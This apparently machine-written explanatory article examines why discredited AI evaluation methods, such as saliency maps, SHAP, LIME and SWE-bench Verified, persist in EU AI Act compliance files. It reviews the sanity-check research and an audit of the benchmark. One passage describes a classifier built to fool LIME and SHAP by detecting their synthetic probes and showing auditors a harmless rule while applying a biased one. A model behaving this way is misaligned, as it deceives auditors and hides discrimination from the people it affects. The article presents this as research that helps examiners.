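# Why discredited evaluation methods persist in compliance documentation

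## What compliance documents are and how a method can be discredited

Compliance documentation is the set of documents an organisation uses to show that it meets a rule: the standards it cites, its submissions to regulators, its audit reports, checklists and technical files. When the rule concerns artificial intelligence (AI), much of the evidence in these documents comes from tests of an AI system or from methods meant to explain its outputs. Researchers have discredited some of these methods by showing that they do not support the claims people base on them, but the methods' names can stay in standards, templates and filings long afterwards.

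On 23 February 2026 the AI company OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that the industry had used since August 2024 to measure how well AI models write software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that some of the tasks were faulty and that some had appeared, with their solutions, in models' training data. The company recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It did so because an audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, had led it to estimate that about 30% of the Pro tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted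 that OpenAI named no replacement this time. A firm that had copied the February advice into its testing checklist in the spring would have had an outdated checklist by summer. Such scores matter beyond rankings because OpenAI uses evaluation results when it decides whether a model is safe to release, including under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks.

### Models, benchmarks and saliency maps

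In this field, a model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the program on many examples (the training data) and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody can tell what a model will do, or why it did something, just by reading its billions of weights, so people who have to vouch for a model rely on indirect methods.

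One of these is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem reported in an open-source software project. The model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a change to the code. The task counts as solved if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, but people draw the much broader conclusion that the model is good at software engineering.

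A saliency map is a heat map over an image. Its bright areas are meant to mark the pixels that counted most towards a single model output, such as the label "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Saliency maps are the image version of feature attribution, which scores every input feature (a pixel, a word, a loan applicant's income) by how much it contributed to the model's output. The best-known feature attribution methods are SHAP and LIME.

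### From a law to a filed document

A filed compliance document is the last in a series of five linked documents, each written by different people. A law sets a general duty, a standard puts that duty into technical terms, guidance explains how to read the law and the standard, a template sets out what a firm has to write down, and the filed document is the template filled in for one product. All five exist under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

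The European Parliament and the governments of the member states wrote the law itself. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as many that employers use in hiring. Among other things, the provider, the firm that puts such a system on the market, must ensure that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The legislators left out the technical detail on purpose. Since 1985, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

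To get a standard, the Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the draft. According to the Commission's published FAQ, the committee's members are experts from industry, academia and wider society who apply through their national standards bodies. The draft then goes through enquiry, a vote and publication, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describes. Commission officials attend the committee (seven had observer status when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman), but they neither vote nor draft. Once the text is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

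A harmonised standard, the EU's term for a standard written at the Commission's request, gets its legal weight from that reference. Under the provision reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Because of this "presumption of conformity", an authority that doubts the system has to prove that it falls short. The first standard under the AI Act to reach this stage, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite. Named tests are more likely to appear in the standards on accuracy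 and robustness, which the Commission has also requested.

The Commission does not pick those tests. It told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard, provided that the standards body has followed the proper procedure and the text matches the essential requirements. The choice of a test method is technical content, so the committee makes it. Outsiders have had trouble finding out who sits on the committee. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

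Committees name particular tests partly because of drafting rules. ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations, and European bodies can adopt their standards in full. The 2021 edition of the ISO/IEC drafting directives tells committees to express requirements as performance wherever possible. For example, a standard for tables should set criteria for stability and strength rather than prescribe four wooden legs. The directives also allow only objectively verifiable requirements and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A committee that wants to require robustness from an AI system therefore has to decide how anyone would check it, and the easiest way is to point to an existing test.

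Regulators write most guidance, which explains how they interpret the law and is usually not binding. The AI Act's codes of practice serve a similar purpose. The Commission has endorsed one for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It describes these codes as voluntary, and following one does not bring the presumption of conformity.

Regulators, consultants, trade associations and firms' own compliance departments all write templates. The AI Act will also have an official one. *Article 11*, the provision on technical documentation in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires the Commission to write a simplified form for smaller companies. A small company that chooses the simplified route must use that form, and notified bodies (organisations that governments designate to check products before sale) must accept it. Anything written into the form will therefore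 be repeated in many companies' files.

The provider must write the last link, the technical documentation for its own system, before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date afterwards. Under Article 11, the documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies enough information to judge that for themselves. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. In the text as it stood in May 2026, these include the testing procedures and test data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Benchmark results would go here. The provider must also describe the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs, which is where a saliency map or SHAP scores would go.

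Annex IV names no evaluation method. It requires the provider to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system in question, and an honest answer would expose a test that no longer measures anything. But under another point, a provider that has applied harmonised standards lists them, while one that has applied none must describe in detail how it met the requirements. Citing a standard is less work than defending a method, and it shows a reader of the file less of the reasoning behind the method.

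### Three ways of being discredited

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. It depends on both the method and the claim, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. A method can turn out to lack validity in three ways.

An evaluation method can be discredited by failing a test of its validity. Some saliency methods produce almost the same heat map after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, so the map can hardly show what the model had learned. A method can also start out sound and later stop being valid. This happens to a benchmark when its tasks or answers get into the training data of the models it is meant to compare, which researchers call contamination. People can also use a method outside the setting it was made for. For example, some people use the four-fifths rule, a ratio from US guidance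 on discrimination in hiring, as a fairness test for any AI system.

These ways of being discredited have different implications for a document. If a saliency method fails when researchers scramble the model's weights, it never showed what its users thought it did, and a standard that recommended it was wrong from the start, though the drafters may have had no way of knowing. A contaminated benchmark may have been the right choice when the document was written, and the fault lies in not revising the entry. The four-fifths rule keeps whatever standing it has in hiring cases, so it would be better to limit where it applies than to remove it from every document.

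Real cases do not always fit a single category. SWE-bench Verified had defective tests from the outset and was also contaminated. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and dropped it in July after learning that some of its tasks were broken, but those tasks were already broken in February. A single critical finding also does not always settle whether a method is discredited, because the method's defenders may reply that the check was unfair or that they never made the claim it refutes. Any statement that a method is discredited therefore has to specify the claim.

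### Mention, recommendation and requirement

A document can require a method or only recommend it, and standards writers use fixed verbs to mark the difference. In the ISO/IEC directives, "shall" marks a requirement, and anyone who deviates from it cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the writers consider particularly suitable without necessarily excluding others. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, list the same verbs and urge committees to decide clearly each time whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it is not.

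A mere mention of a method in an example, a note, a bibliography or a background passage ranks below both. ISO and IEC technical reports can only mention a method, because the directives forbid them from containing requirements, recommendations or permissions.

Three invented sentences show the difference. "Feature attribution methods include SHAP" is a mention, "The provider should use SHAP to explain individual decisions" is a recommendation, and "The provider shall report SHAP scores for each decision" is a requirement. If researchers showed that SHAP scores do not explain decisions of the relevant kind, anyone could ignore the mention, which in another context might have been part of a warning against SHAP. Under the recommendation, the provider could choose a better method, but a cautious compliance officer would probably stay with SHAP because departing from it invites questions. Under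 the requirement, even a provider that had read the research would have to report SHAP scores or give up its claim to conform, so every conforming provider would file uninformative numbers.

Under the ISO/IEC directives, a standard imposes no obligation by itself, even where it uses "shall". An obligation arises only when something else, such as legislation or a contract, refers to the standard. How serious a case of persistence is therefore depends on both the verb and the document's legal or contractual force. A "shall" in a standard that no law cites binds the firms that choose to follow it. Harmonised standards are also formally voluntary, but a provider that departs from one loses the presumption of conformity for the relevant requirements and has to demonstrate conformity itself. OpenAI's advice on SWE-bench Pro was a recommendation with no legal force, and one blog post was enough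 to withdraw it.

Filings should be treated separately from other compliance documents because they record what a provider did and seldom tell anyone else what to do. A filing may include a discredited method because a standard required it, the template had a box for it, or an engineer liked it. The remedy is to amend the standard in the first case, change the template in the second, and have an examiner ask the provider for better evidence in the third. Counting the filings that contain the method doesn't show which reason applies, so someone has to trace each use back to its source.

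## How saliency maps and feature attributions failed their tests

A provider that files a saliency map or a table of SHAP scores is claiming to know which inputs, such as pixels or columns of a loan application, drove its model's output. Governance tools, medical device submissions and ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability, all mention such methods. Since 2018 researchers have tested the claim by scrambling models, comparing heat maps with radiologists' drawings and building models designed to deceive. The results are strong evidence against treating these methods as proof of what a model relied on. It is less clear which individual methods have failed, because the best-known test has itself drawn serious criticism.

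### How the methods produce their scores

An image classifier turns an image into one number per label, such as "pneumonia", and the label with the highest number wins. Write f(x) for the number that one label gets when the image is x. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that number:

score of pixel i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

A saliency map shows, for each pixel i, the rate at which the model's output f would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. Software computes these rates for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network's layers (backpropagation), then shows large values as bright pixels. For a toy model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the model's weights, (w₁, w₂). For a deep network, the gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to one image, and the map often looks like speckle.

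Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass to get a cleaner picture. Many image networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any unit that was at zero for this image. Guided backpropagation also stops it wherever the signal itself is negative:

signal passed back = signal received, if the unit was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

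The pictures are sharper, but they no longer show the derivative of the model's output.

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer. By that point the network has condensed the image into a stack of coarse grids, A¹, A², A³ and so on, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, the average gradient of f over the grid's cells, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

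αₖ = average over all cells of ∂f / ∂Aᵏ
map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Enlarging Grad-CAM's small map to the size of the full image produces the soft blobs familiar from medical AI papers. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map.

Two other methods also use gradients. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image, usually black, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

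LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by greying out patches of a photo or drawing new values for the columns of a loan application, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to these input-output pairs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores.

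SHAP borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. With n features in the set N, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every subset S of N that leaves out i

Here v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when feature i joins S. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Fifty features have more than a quadrillion subsets, so software generally approximates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. It must also substitute values for the features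 outside S, since a trained model cannot run with half its inputs missing, and the choice of substitutes can completely change the scores.

### Scrambling the model

Before 2018, people judged saliency methods largely by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum requirement. If a map shows what a model has learned, destroying that learning must change the map.

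"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, using three kinds of randomisation. In cascading randomisation, it replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned was left, and drew a new map at every stage. In the layer-by-layer version, it randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers each map depended on. For the label test, it trained a network on images with shuffled labels until the network got more than 95% of those labels right. The network could do this only by memorising them, since its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The paper then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned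 diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

The team mainly used Inception v3, a widely distributed classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and scrambled the network in 17 stages. They also trained two smaller kinds of network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), and applied guided backpropagation to an Inception v4 network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays.

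They used four measures of how alike two maps were. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One was calculated with plus and minus signs and the other on absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), comes from image processing and approximates visual resemblance. The fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 images with pure noise, and all four came out close to zero.

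Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized, and on the bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from the trained network and an entirely random one. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, so the paper alone does not discredit Grad-CAM, and a critic who cites it against a Grad-CAM heat map in a medical file is misreading it. However, when similarity was measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps from the randomized Inception network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

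Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the absolute-value correlation, SSIM and edge measure all stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the image, which explains the difference. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the product still looked like the image, particularly for digits on a black background. They did not test LIME or SHAP, so these results are not evidence about either.

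They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Some maps looked strikingly similar to that output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An analysis of a network with a single convolutional layer suggests why. The gradient at a pixel in such a network depends on which of the units around it are active. Pixels in a uniform patch of sky all have the same pattern of active units, so they get the same gradient. A pixel on the outline of a bird has a different pattern and stands out, even if the filter is random. A person who expects the model to use the bird then sees a bird in the map and takes it as confirmation.

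### The dispute over the test

The criticism began before the main paper was out, when Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018) answered the team's earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent integrated gradients, one of the methods the workshop paper criticized. They pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, that integrated gradients with a black baseline must give every black pixel a score of zero, and that two lists sharing that many zeros will correlate strongly whatever else they contain. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 once half of their entries are shared zeros. The correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4 when Sundararajan and Taly left out the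 black pixels, and to zero when they instead kept the scores' signs. They added that this did not show the method was trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it was untrustworthy. The main paper reported results both with and without signs, which changed the result for integrated gradients from a failure to a mixed one.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, then measured the effect of multiplying by the image directly, by running integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without that final step. Without it, the maps looked random from about the third scrambled layer on, and their structural similarity to the original was roughly half as high. Guided backpropagation still failed. With BERT, a language model they had adapted to judge whether film reviews were positive, both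 versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as they scrambled the first layer. A verdict from photos may thus be wrong for text, which is a problem for any document that gives a method a single grade.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a deeper objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the task confounds the test. Because an MNIST picture contains only a digit, even an untrained network responds mainly to the digit, which is also what a good map of a trained model should highlight. The maps of the trained and untrained networks can therefore agree even when the method is not at fault. ImageNet photos, most of which show one centred object, may have the same problem.

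So they designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit. They also pasted together pairs of small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. On all of these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and on the photo pairs the trained network's map highlighted the espresso. It therefore passed this modified test, just as the plain gradient did.

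The evidence for this is a set of example pictures from a handful of artificial tasks. It shows that guided backpropagation *can* respond to what a model has learned, but gives little indication of how often it does. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for explaining it, but they object that a properly run check may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

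*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that methods that do badly on the randomization test can be better at finding the regions a model relies on. The paper scored several methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with an occlusion test, which blurs the 30 regions that a map ranks highest and records how far the model's confidence drops, on the reasoning that hiding what mattered should lower it most. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the randomization test, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that five of the six authors had helped invent.

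Binder and colleagues traced the contradiction to two causes. The first is that SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so it comes out lowest when they are statistically unrelated, as a map and random noise are. A method that produces noisy maps, as plain gradients do in deep networks, therefore looks more sensitive to the model than it is. The second cause is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no upper layer, trained or random, can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after scrambling. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one of the later layers in a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, the outputs changed little, so a faithful map should also change little.

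That second point is weaker at the end of the cascade, when every trained layer has been scrambled and guided backpropagation still drew almost the same bones. Binder and colleagues do not dispute the underlying principle. They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check on whether scrambling changes a map at all, but reject it for ranking the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. Two of the four authors had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues. One revision averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise that had flattered the gradient methods. Their results got worse, and the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other revision drops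 the comparison of maps altogether. It measures the disorder ξ in a map (the entropy of a histogram of its scores) before and after the whole network becomes random, and reports the relative increase:

q = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

A faithful map should become more disordered, so q should be positive. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 order. In some settings, Grad-CAM and two other methods ranked below a control that assigned scores at random, though by small margins. No method led on every task, and all scored poorly in absolute terms. Yet every method's maps changed to some degree when the network did, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommended.

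The revised tests are not reliable enough to base a judgment on. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether their results stay stable under trivial disturbances and change under severe ones. Depending on the setting, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the revisions scored between 0.53 and 0.74.

The statement that guided backpropagation failed the sanity checks is accurate for the 2018 experiments but too strong as a general verdict. A narrower claim withstands all of the objections. On ordinary pictures of one object, a guided backpropagation map can look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything, so the map alone is not evidence of what the model learned. Yona and Greenfeld's argument explains why the maps look alike and may show that the method is not at fault, but it does not help an examiner who has only one map in the file.

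### Heat maps against radiologists

A saliency map can depend on the model and still point to the wrong place. In medicine, researchers can check this because radiologists can outline where a disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did so for ten findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, and released part of the outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set so that the researchers could compare how closely the heat maps and the other experts matched the reference. The team tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on groups of 30 trained networks.

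The study compared the maps with the reference outlines using two measures. Overlap is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Hit rate, which is more lenient, is how often the brightest point of the map lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings it did about a quarter worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. It was significantly worse on five findings by overlap and on seven by hit rate. The largest gap was on lung lesions, at 76.2% by overlap, and the maps generally did worst on small or irregular shapes. On two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did.

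The model was excellent at deciding whether an X-ray contained a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the average overlap between heat map and device was 0.163. A reader who took the map as a record of the model's reasoning might therefore reject a good model. It is also possible that the map was right and the model recognised these patients by something other than the device.

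Saporta and colleagues stress that the cause of poor overlap cannot be determined from the map alone. The model may be good and the saliency method bad, a good method may have exposed a bad model, or both may be bad. Their results therefore do not show that Grad-CAM misrepresents models. They suspect that resolution is part of the problem, since a Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14 cells is stretched over an X-ray of roughly 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers some 20,000 pixels. The radiologists were also an imperfect standard, with a best average overlap with the reference of 0.720, for an enlarged heart. Still, the team judged saliency methods not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, which is what many people want from a heat map next to a diagnosis.

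Other studies have found much better agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps for 912 CT images had an average overlap of 0.72 with the lesions that radiologists had marked, and the brightest point fell on the lesion 91% of the time. Three radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the maps. But they read every scan first without the map and then with it, so part of the gain may come from the second look. Together with the chest X-ray results, this suggests that location accuracy has to be measured for each model and disease, so a manufacturer cannot rely on figures from a paper about a different scanner.

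### One name, two answers

SHAP and LIME dominate for tabular data, as in lending or hiring, where the main problem is that columns are correlated. A simple example is a model with two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second, f = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = +1, so the output is +1. The average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

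SHAP needs v(S) for each subset of features. The conditional version infers a missing feature from the known ones. If x₂ is +1, then x₁ must also be +1, so the expected output is 1. The interventional version draws the missing feature from its overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. With x₂ fixed at +1, x₁ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the expected output is 0.

| Features with their actual value | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
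|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley formula for two features averages what a feature adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. Under the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 when it is first and nothing when it is second, because knowing x₂ is already enough to predict the output. The same holds for x₂, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. Under the interventional version, x₁ adds 1 in either position and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0.

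Both calculations are correct. The interventional scores show which input the model's formula uses, while the conditional scores show which inputs carry information about the output. Suppose x₂ is an applicant's sex and x₁ is a job code that happens to match it perfectly. A lender with the interventional scores can report that sex contributed nothing, while one with the conditional scores has to report that it accounted for half of the decision, though the model never used it. Both are called SHAP, so an examiner can't tell which scores a lender used if the record lists only "SHAP".

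Cickovic and Serafino found that even mild correlation had large effects in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground. They generated two artificial datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median strength of about 0.20. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance. They fitted four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, applied SHAP, LIME and two other attribution methods, and repeated everything 500 times.

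All the methods ranked features in close to their true order when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank correlation with the true order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative correlations, meaning that the methods tended to rank important features below unimportant ones. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten. A firm with one dataset gets one ranking, so it cannot see how much that ranking would have changed with a different sample.

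The experiment compared the scores with the formula that generated the data, but a fitted model need not follow that formula. If a random forest relies on a feature that is merely correlated with the true driver, a high score for that feature correctly describes the forest. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence against reading SHAP or LIME scores as the causes of a real-world outcome than against reading them as an account of the model. Writers of compliance files can easily slip from one reading to the other. Cickovic and Serafino note that conditional SHAP relaxes the independence assumption, but it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is computationally demanding and fragile when there are many features.

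### Deception and proof

Another weakness of the interventional calculation is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. To find the value for x₂ alone, it combines x₁ = −1 with x₂ = +1, which no real applicant has. LIME's altered copies can be just as unrealistic. Whoever builds the model decides how it behaves on such inputs, and that choice doesn't change the model's output for real applicants.

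In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a biased classifier designed to mislead both explanation methods. It combined a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector trained to distinguish real data from the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The classifier applied the biased rule to real data and the harmless rule to the artificial inputs, so the explanation described a rule that was never applied to anyone. They tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 loan applicants. On the defendants' records, the biased rule used race alone, yet the attack could make a meaningless feature replace race as the top-ranked feature in the explanations. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

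This trick takes intent and doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes an honestly built model. It matters for compliance because the firm that builds the model usually also produces the explanation and gains if the result looks harmless. An auditor who receives only the scores has no protection against the trick, but one with access to the model can run it on real cases and compare the outputs for people who differ in race.

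*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) showed that attributions can fail even when nobody has built the model to deceive. The theorems cover methods whose scores are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. People usually count these properties as virtues, and SHAP and integrated gradients have both. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering basic questions about behaviour, such as whether the output would go up if a feature increased a little.

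Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input being explained. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the difference, which is 1. The score doesn't depend on the shape of the curve between or beyond those two points, so it is 1 whether the output is rising or falling at the input. An applicant who sees "income: +1" and tries to earn slightly more might therefore lower their chances.

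The theorems establish what can happen across a whole class of models, but not how often it happens. The problem disappears for linear models, where the score is tied to the slope. The paper's practical advice is to define the question first, then test the model directly by repeatedly changing the income and observing the output. Cickovic and Serafino similarly suggest studying how outputs respond to structured "what if" changes in the inputs.

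### Where the methods can still be used

The research firmly rules out offering a heat map or a list of scores, without further evidence, as proof of how a model decides. This applies even to the methods with better records. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests, but that established only that its maps respond to the model. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* cautions that an anatomically plausible highlight in its own Grad-CAM maps of X-rays does not establish that the model found the disease there, because the maps can also highlight normal anatomy or an image artefact correlated with the label.

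Saliency maps need to be much less reliable for finding bugs than for showing that a model has none. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed the Grad-CAM maps of 100 correctly classified images and saw attention to visible artefacts in nine of them. Developers can follow up on such a map by covering the artefact, rerunning the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, they have found a fault, and their evidence is the changed diagnosis rather than the map. If it does not, they have spent only a few minutes on a misleading map. The other 91 maps do not show that the model is free of faults, because an edge detector can also produce a plausible picture without using the model.

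## How benchmarks stop measuring what they are said to measure

A benchmark can be good evidence when a standard first names it and poor evidence two years later, even if neither has changed. This can happen through contamination, faulty scoring or saturation. Contamination lets a model recall a solution from its training data instead of working one out. Faulty scoring rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them.

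SWE-bench Verified had both contamination, which makes a model look better than it is, and tests that reject correct answers, which make it look worse. Which error matters more depends on the claim the score is used to support. A buyer choosing a coding assistant should worry about contamination. A company checking whether its model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework, should worry at least as much about tests that understate what the model can do.

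### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Verified was already a repaired version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that drew its tasks from 12 Python projects and used the projects' own tests for grading. Some of those tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The projects' programmers had written them to check one particular fix, so the tests sometimes rejected other fixes that worked just as well. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 for Verified. Verified scores soon became a standard item in announcements of new models. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, the group once estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks still had errors.

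By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best reported score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

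Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required a detail the task never mentioned. One task involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, and its tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for extra features. A task from a mathematics library describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed that bug and failed on the other two.

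In numbers, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. With the best score at 80.9%, only 2.7 points remained, the equivalent of 13 or 14 tasks. That is less than the statistical uncertainty of a single score. If the 500 tasks count as a random sample of programming work, the 95% margin around a score of 80% is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.035

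or about 3.5 points either way.

The audit could still have missed flaws, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble solving. This sample is good for finding tests that are too strict, but a test that is too lenient accepts wrong answers, so its task looks solved and is less likely to be included.

### Answers that models remember

The figure of 83.6% holds only if no model can pass a test for an unstated detail, but a model that has seen the solution can. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution.

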